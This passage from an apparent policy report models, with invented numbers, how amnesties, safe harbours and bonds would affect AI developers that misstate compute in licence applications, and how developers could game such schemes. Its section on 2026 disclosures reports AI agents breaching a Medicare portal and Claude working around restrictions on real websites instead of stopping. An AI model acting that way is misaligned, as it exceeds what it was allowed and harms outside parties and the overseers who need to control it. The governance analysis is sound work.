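Confidentiality limits how much rivalry a reward can create. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to restrict who sees the full compute total, and an employee who has signed a secrecy agreement may think it forbids reporting even when the law says otherwise. Loyalty is also a limit, and many employees own shares, so a large fine would cost them money. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, which makes reporting socially harder. Employees may also sincerely believe that their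 company is more careful than its rivals and that a penalty would only help someone worse. The moral motives that were so common among the 30 whistleblowers could then keep people silent.

### What MIRI's draft offers a state that declares late

MIRI's draft has no amnesty or leniency for late declarations, and no provision for treating a state that reports its own run better than one that inspectors catch. It is also much stricter than the example licence, because it bans training above 10^24 operations and requires advance approval above 10^22. A state that discovers a run above these limits must report and stop it, and may resume only with approval.

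A state would have good reason to worry about confessing to a concealed training run. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of destroying humanity. Other states may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, decides what to do about violations. It could be lenient, as the IAEA's Board was with South Korea, but a state couldn't count on that. The draft does require attacks to stop once the forbidden work has verifiably ended, so a state has more to gain from stopping the work than from confessing to it.

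States must also declare every cluster larger than 16 H100s within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. This deadline is for first declarations and includes no leniency for earlier false statements. States then update their registers at least every 90 days, so a state that had left out some chips could add them to the next update and hope nobody asked where they came from, as the taxpayers who made quiet disclosures did. The draft doesn't specify how officials should treat chips that appear late.

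Two other provisions might still bring hidden violations to light. Governments may buy chips from owners who come forward, or let them keep the chips in a monitored building with cheap electricity. Scher and colleagues expect this to work best for clusters of about 100 H100s or fewer, which are the hardest to find. This offer is closer to a reward than to leniency, and owning the chips wasn't illegal before the agreement. The draft also protects people who report false declarations. It cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop them and offers them and their families asylum. It doesn't pay them, because a state might see that as paying its citizens to betray it. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations could provide enough assurance by themselves, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

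### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

AI companies have recently published a good deal of embarrassing information about their own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its AI agents had misbehaved, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). By 16 October it had published 19 cases. It rated two of the latest "critical", but hadn't discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses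 four more rogue AI incidents*).

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 9 October, Anthropic published a similar account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

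No company used these incident reports to correct a statement in a licence application or admit that it had misled a regulator. The reports do suggest that developers will sometimes publish things that make them look bad, which is weak evidence that they might use an amnesty. It is weak because most of these incidents affected outsiders. A website owner or a government might have found traces of an agent in its own records, so the companies had reason to expect exposure if they said nothing. An uncounted training branch leaves no traces on anyone else's computers. It is also easier for a company to admit that its software did something unexpected than that its managers signed a false declaration.

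The delays are less encouraging, because a company that discovers its agents' actions months late may be just as slow to notice an error in its compute records. Publishing incidents also didn't stop California from suing OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. Other developers may conclude that openness does little to help them in court.

There seems to be no public case of an AI developer correcting a false statement to a regulator. That may not mean much yet, because California's law has been in force for less than a year and New York's hasn't taken effect, so developers have made few statements they could correct. A regulator might also keep a correction confidential.

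## What an amnesty for AI licence misstatements would surface, and how it could be gamed

Nobody has run an amnesty for AI licence statements, so any forecast of who would use one has to be inferred from the incentives and the record of other programmes. Much would depend on whether a developer that confesses is allowed to keep what it gained by lying.

### One concealed run, two offers

Suppose a developer leaves a training run out of its licence application. It avoids the stricter tests and gains 25 by releasing its model early. If the authority finds out, the developer loses that gain, pays a penalty of 100 and bears a collateral cost of 15, which makes 140 in total. (These numbers are invented too.)

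The authority now offers to waive the penalty for developers that confess. Confessing then costs a developer the collateral 15 if it may keep the gain, and 40 if it must give the gain up. Staying silent has an expected cost of 140 times the probability of detection. Confessing is therefore cheaper when that probability is above 15/140 (about 11%) if the developer keeps the gain, or above 40/140 (about 29%) if it doesn't.

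| Detection probability | Average cost of silence | Does it confess if it keeps the gain (cost 15)? | Does it confess if it gives up the gain (cost 40)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | No | No |
| 30% | 42 | Yes | Yes, barely |
| 40% | 56 | Yes | Yes |

Neither offer works at 5%, which is roughly the earlier estimate for training branches that a developer runs on its own chips and doesn't report. An amnesty would therefore probably miss this omission, which is the easiest false statement to make.

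Letting developers keep the gain produces more confessions, but it can also give developers that haven't lied yet a reason to lie. At 30% detection with no leniency, lying earns 25 and costs 42 on average, a net loss of 17, so a calculating developer tells the truth. Under a standing offer that lets it keep the gain, the same developer can lie, collect 25, confess and pay 15, for a profit of 10. If it also had to surrender the gain, it would lose 15.

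Requiring developers to surrender the gain discourages most deliberate liars from confessing. Without leniency, lying is profitable only if the detection probability is below 25/140, or 18%. A developer that lied on purpose presumably thought the probability was below that level. If it must give up the gain, it won't confess until the probability passes 29%. As with bribery, something has to change after the lie before the developer will confess, such as an employee complaining or a new chief executive reading the old logs.

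The authority can also cause the change itself. Suppose it announces that better inspections will raise detection from 5% to 40% on 1 January, and that an amnesty window will close the day before. A developer's expected loss from staying silent then rises from 7 to 56, so it should confess even if it has to give up the gain.

However, the company must believe the announcement that detection will improve. If it has to surrender its gain, it will confess only if it thinks the chance of improvement is above 67%, but if it can keep the gain, the threshold is 16%. A law that has already passed, with a budget and staff, would be more convincing than a press release. The improvement must also help inspectors find old runs. Rewards for employees who report violations and access to cloud companies' old bills might do this, but chips that record their own work would reveal nothing about a run that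 ended last year.

### Errors and arguable readings

An amnesty should work better for honest errors. Suppose a developer discovers that it miscounted. If it corrects the figure without a penalty, it pays 4 for the strict tests it skipped and bears a collateral cost of 5, for a total of 9. If it says nothing and the authority later proves that it knew, it bears the same costs as a liar, 4 + 100 + 15 = 119. If the authority finds the error but can't prove that the developer knew, it fines the developer 20 for carelessness, for a total of 4 + 20 + 5 = 29. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 74, so the developer should correct the figure if the chance of detection is above 12%. If the correction itself drew the fine of 20, the threshold would be 39%.

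Favourable readings of unclear rules could be the largest group of misstatements. A developer that left out its teacher model because the rules didn't mention one will hesitate to send a letter conceding that it should have included it. The authority could rule that teacher models must be included and give everyone 90 days to refile without a penalty. The EPA got thousands of chemical studies from a similar arrangement.

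If the rules stay vague, companies can keep arguing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how American car makers, faced with unclear rules on which safety-defect documents to hand over, denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers and said the problems had nothing to do with safety. One car maker later voluntarily recalled its cars for the same problems the regulator had identified.

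Two American proposals from 2026 would protect developers who make honest mistakes but not those who lie. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group ARI, would protect a developer that finds and corrects its own filing errors in good faith, and penalise knowingly false statements. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Jay Obernolte, would ban knowingly inaccurate statements in the reports that developers publish with new models. It would exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and let developers amend their reports on safety incidents.

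That limit is defensible because it gives nobody a reason to lie. But under either proposal, a developer that lied gains nothing by admitting it, so it would probably call the lie an error, as a dishonest importer would. The regulator could use the corrected number to decide which tests the model needs, but not whether to believe the developer's next application.

### Giving up a model

The gain from a concealed training run is harder to hand over than the profit from a contract won through bribery, because it consists of a model, a head start over rivals and whatever the researchers learned.

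Deleting the model is the closest equivalent to handing over a profit. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) notes that regulators sometimes seek to delete an entire trained model, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. Most discussion of this remedy concerns models trained on data that the developer had no right to use. Gentler options may exist in those cases. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) discusses methods for removing the improper data and its effects, although it is very difficult to work out how one piece of data affected a finished model. These methods don't suit an understated training run, because if the developer was allowed to train the model and only avoided the tests, the model has no illegal part to remove.

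Deletion can also take far more from the developer than it gained by lying. The model might be worth 200, of which only 25 came from skipping the tests. If the developer must delete the model whether it confesses or is caught, it loses 215 by confessing and 315 by being caught. It then confesses only if the chance of detection is above 68%, so an authority that insists on deletion should expect few confessions.

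But deletion may leave much of the gain in place. A developer could delete its undeclared teacher model and keep the released model that learned from it, and its researchers would still know which methods work. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes a rule for a similar problem in copyright. If the first model's training was unlawful, later models trained mainly on its outputs, or distilled from its weights, would be presumed tainted too. A licensing authority could adopt a similar rule, but after a few generations of models it might cover everything the company sells. The paper cites a warning from the legal scholar Mark Lemley about extending this kind of reasoning too far.

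A deployment delay would match the actual gain more closely. If honest developers spend four months on strict tests, a developer that skipped them could have to withdraw its model for four months, plus a margin for having lied. In the running example, where better methods would close the gap in about six months, this delay would remove most of the developer's head start. It would have to cover internal use too, or the company could keep using the model for research. The delay would also hurt innocent customers who had built products on the model.

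The mildest option is a new review, in which the model takes the tests it should have taken before. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a safety certificate remain valid only while its assumptions hold, and that the certifier flag or downgrade it when something material changes. A corrected compute figure could trigger this automatically, before anyone decides whether the developer deserves punishment. But if the model passes, the developer keeps most of its gain. With tests costing 4, lying and then confessing is worth 25 − 4 − 15 = +6. A review is therefore good for safety but needs to be combined with a delay or a payment.

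Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would probably object to treating a late review as a cure. Writing about copyright, they argue that later fixes can't undo an infringement that was complete when the developer copied the work. A thief who returns stolen goods may get a lighter sentence but has still stolen them. In their view, courts may have to strip the developer's gains and in some cases apply the remedy to the model itself. Part of this applies to licences, because a late test doesn't change the fact that people used an untested model for months. But a late test still helps keep dangerous models out of use, which is the purpose of the licence.

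The authority doesn't have to take the whole gain from a developer that confesses. To make planned lying unprofitable, it must take more than the gain minus the collateral cost, which is 10 in the example. If it takes 12, lying and then confessing is worth −2. If developers that stay silent still lose everything when caught, the threshold for confessing falls from 29% to 19%. However, the authority can only estimate the gain and the collateral cost. If the collateral cost is actually 5, the authority has to take more than 20. Taking too much is probably safer than taking too little, since it only leads to fewer confessions.

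### Ways to game an amnesty

Developers could exploit an amnesty in at least five ways. Each has a fairly obvious remedy, and each remedy has a cost:

| What the developer does | Rule against it | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Admits a small omission to hide a large one | Keep inspecting developers that confess, and punish an incomplete confession as a new lie | Developers that told the whole truth face inspections too |
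| Waits until the run has paid off | Take past earnings, and charge more for later corrections | Developers that discover a lie late may stay silent |
| Sends a flood of trivial corrections | Give leniency only for errors that the developer marks as affecting its licence | Some developers will misjudge which errors matter |
| Confesses just before exposure | End the full waiver once an inquiry or press report is on its way | Some developers that miss the deadline will take their chances |
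| Holds out for another amnesty | Never improve the terms | The authority can't correct an offer that was too harsh |

A developer could game the amnesty by confessing to only part of what it hid. Suppose it has hidden a large training run and a trivial one, and faces a 30% chance of detection. Confessing to both and giving up the gain costs 40, while being caught hiding the large run costs 140. If the developer admits only the trivial run, at a cost of 5, and the inspectors relax so that the chance of finding the large run falls to 10%, its average cost is 5 + 14 = 19, which is less than the cost of a full confession. If the inspectors stay as alert as before, the average cost rises to 5 + 42 = 47, and a full confession is cheaper.

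An extra penalty for incomplete confessions, which Strabag never had to pay, would widen the difference. But inspectors would still have to find what is missing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that it is very difficult to get information complete enough to rule out most errors and fraud. Better records would help, and GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), American agencies published guidance the following month that asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs. The guidance is voluntary and concerns incidents during training and testing, but the same logs could show which runs took place.

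Waiting is attractive whenever the developer can keep what it has already earned. Deleting the model doesn't prevent this, because an old model may have little value left. If the developer has already collected 23 of its gain of 25, deletion removes only the remaining 2, and the lie is still worth 25 − 2 − 15 = +8.

A charge that rises with time discourages waiting, but if it rises too steeply it can also discourage late reporting. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If an uncorrected statement counts as a continuing violation, which a court might have to decide, the maximum is $10 million after 10 days and $200 million after 200. A new executive who discovers a predecessor's lie on day 200 could cost the company $200 million by reporting it. With a 30% chance of detection, staying silent would cost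 about $60 million on average, rising slightly with each further day.

It would be fairer to count the time from when the company discovers the false statement, but outsiders can't easily check that date. Hoefer describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. That was fairly quick measured from detection, but the police measured from the tip and criticised a delay of about two months.

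A flood of corrections can hide an important one. Suppose a developer sends 200 corrections, one of which mentions the concealed run, and officials have time to check 20. If they choose at random, they have a 90% chance of missing it, yet the developer can claim to have disclosed it. Some developers would send a flood of corrections without meaning to hide anything, as when companies rushed to report borderline conduct to American cartel officials in 2005. Wei and Heim warn that reporting systems with low thresholds can fill up with reports of little use.

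High thresholds also create loopholes. Wei and Heim cite research on state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting. Companies didn't report these thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw a 13.1% decrease in consumer complaints about data breaches. If an AI authority excused small compute errors, developers could likewise split a large omission into several small ones, unless the authority added them up.

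Confessing just before exposure is the hardest of these to prevent, because even making the developer surrender its gain isn't enough. Suppose a lie has a 30% chance of being exposed, but in two thirds of those cases the developer gets a warning, such as a journalist's call, in time to confess. Overall, the developer has a 20% chance of confessing and paying 40, and a 10% chance of being caught and paying 140, for an average of 22. The lie gains 25, so it is worth +3 on average, compared with −17 without leniency.

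If a developer that confesses after a warning gets only half off the penalty, it pays 90 instead of 40, and lying is worth −7. But confessing is then better than silence only if exposure is at least 64% likely, so a developer that has received only a vague press inquiry may decide to wait. The rule would also apply to some companies that were already investigating in good faith, as Extreme Networks was when a journalist called.

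The harm from expecting another amnesty depends mostly on its terms. Let *a* be the chance that a window opens in time and lets the developer keep its gain. At 30% detection, lying is worth

−17(1 − a) + 10a = −17 + 27a

which is positive if *a* is above 63%. If the window requires surrender, the value is −17 + 2a, which is negative however certain the window is. Repeated windows of that kind wouldn't make lying worthwhile in this example, though developers that had already lied might still hold out for better terms, as taxpayers seem to do. A legislature can promise never to improve the terms, but a later legislature can break the promise.

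### Safe harbours and bonds

Researchers who want AI developers to report more have mostly proposed protecting the reports, and have said little about earlier lies. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that developers hold back because reports could damage their reputation, expose them to lawsuits or reveal secrets to competitors. They add that a duty to disclose test results might discourage some developers from testing rigorously. For a mandatory system, they propose a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability that arises from taking part, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

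They suggest modelling the safe harbour on environmental and financial regulation. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) also considers the EPA's Audit Policy, among other existing programmes, for AI auditing. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early incident reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that incident reporting may work better when reporters have a shared interest in reporting a risk, or when it comes with safe harbours or other incentives. A developer has no such interest in reporting its own false compute figure, so it would need an incentive.

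A safe harbour reduces the collateral cost. Hoefer points out that a candid report can tell plaintiffs and prosecutors what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. If courts couldn't use the confession in this way, a developer's collateral cost from confessing might fall from 15 to 5, while a developer that got caught would still bear 15:

| | No safe harbour | Safe harbour |
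|---|---|---|
| Threshold for confessing, gain surrendered | 29% | 21% |
| Threshold for confessing, gain kept | 11% | 4% |
| Value of lying and then confessing, gain surrendered | −15 | −5 |
| Value of lying and then confessing, gain kept | +10 | +20 |

A safe harbour that lets developers keep the gain is the only combination here that works at 5% detection. It also makes lying most profitable, so it would be reckless as a standing policy. If developers must surrender the gain, the safe harbour produces more confessions and planned lying still loses money.

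As in cartel cases, victims would bear some of the cost. A narrow safe harbour would limit this by barring plaintiffs only from using the letter itself. They could still prove the same facts from other records. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports conditional safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, but warns against giving developers "something for nothing", such as broad protection from liability in exchange for a shallow audit. ARI's blueprint goes further and gives developers no immunity or safe harbour for complying with it.

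Kolt and colleagues suggest something like a refundable bond for voluntary reporting. Developers would pay money in before joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Applying this to licences extends their idea. Suppose each developer deposits 20 and forfeits it if the authority catches the developer lying. Getting caught then costs 160, and the threshold for confessing and surrendering the gain falls from 29% to 25%.

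A bond would be most useful where the law keeps penalties low, as in California, because a licence could require a deposit much larger than the maximum fine. The authority would also hold the money already. But a bond does little when detection is unlikely. If the chance of detection is 5%, a deposit of 20 raises the average cost of silence from 7 to 8, and raising that cost to 40 would require a deposit of 660. If capital costs 5% a year, a deposit of 660 costs every developer 33 a year, including the honest ones, which is more than a liar gains from the concealed run. Returning the bond in stages reduces this cost, but it also leaves a liar with less to lose.

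### Information or punishment

Supporters of an amnesty can argue that the authority needs the information more than the money. A fine does not make a model safer, but officials who have the correct compute figure can see that the model needs stricter tests. Suppose ten developers have lied and each has a 30% chance of being caught. Without an amnesty, the authority catches three on average and collects 300 in penalties. With an amnesty that requires surrender, all ten should come forward. The authority gives up the 300 and learns about seven more models. If even one of those seven is dangerous, the amnesty looks well worth the lost penalties.

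Wei and Heim's best precedent is aviation. Since 1975, people who work in American aviation have sent more than two million safety reports to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim say the system has revealed safety information unavailable elsewhere. They also explain that few systems try both to learn from reports and to punish people for them, because the threat of a fine discourages reporting.

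This would probably not transfer to licence statements. The American railway regulator copied the system, also with NASA's help, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be reluctant too, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. A more basic difference is that an anonymous report about a confusing runway sign helps every airport, while one saying that some developer understated its compute is almost useless. The authority has to know which model to test, and that would also reveal which developer to punish.

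Opponents worry about the developers that told the truth. An honest developer pays for the strict tests and releases its model months later than a rival that lies, releases first and confesses when convenient. If the rival keeps its gain, it finishes 10 ahead in the example. The honest developer may even finish behind, because some of the rival's 25 probably came from customers who would otherwise have waited. Making the rival pay its gain to the authority doesn't return those customers. After a year or two of this, the honest developer's board may reasonably doubt that telling the truth is worthwhile.

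They can also argue that a lie is evidence about safety. The authority can't check most of what a developer says about its tests, safeguards and internal models, so it has to rely on the developer's honesty. A company that lied about its compute may have lied about those too, and closing the matter once it corrects one number would ignore that evidence. The authority could respond by waiving the penalty but inspecting the company more closely for several years, though some developers would find that worse than the fine.

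Both sides have a good case, but they are partly arguing about different offers. The objection about honest developers is very strong against a standing policy that lets liars keep their gains, but much weaker against a single window that requires them to surrender those gains and closes as detection rises. Under that second offer, a liar ends up 15 worse off than if it had told the truth. Supporters can't claim much for any offer that requires surrender while detection stays at 5%, because hardly anyone would use it.

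The main disagreement is over lies that the authority has almost no chance of finding. In the example, developers would admit these only during a window that offered a safe harbour and required no surrender, and each liar would keep 20 of its 25. Someone who thinks an untested model could cause a catastrophe might accept that once, but someone who expects developers to plan their next false statement around the next window would refuse. Nobody has evidence from AI developers that could settle this. The offshore account programmes suggest that windows do prompt disclosure and that people do plan around the next one, but those programmes concerned unpaid tax, where a mistake costs money that the government can usually collect later.

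An authority could reduce the unfairness by rewarding honest developers too. It might review applications faster, or return bonds sooner, for developers whose past declarations had passed an inspection. This would give developers more reason to tell the truth from the start, without penalising confession more heavily. However, the authority would have to inspect developers that nobody suspects, and faster reviews would be a benefit only if the tests remained just as strict.
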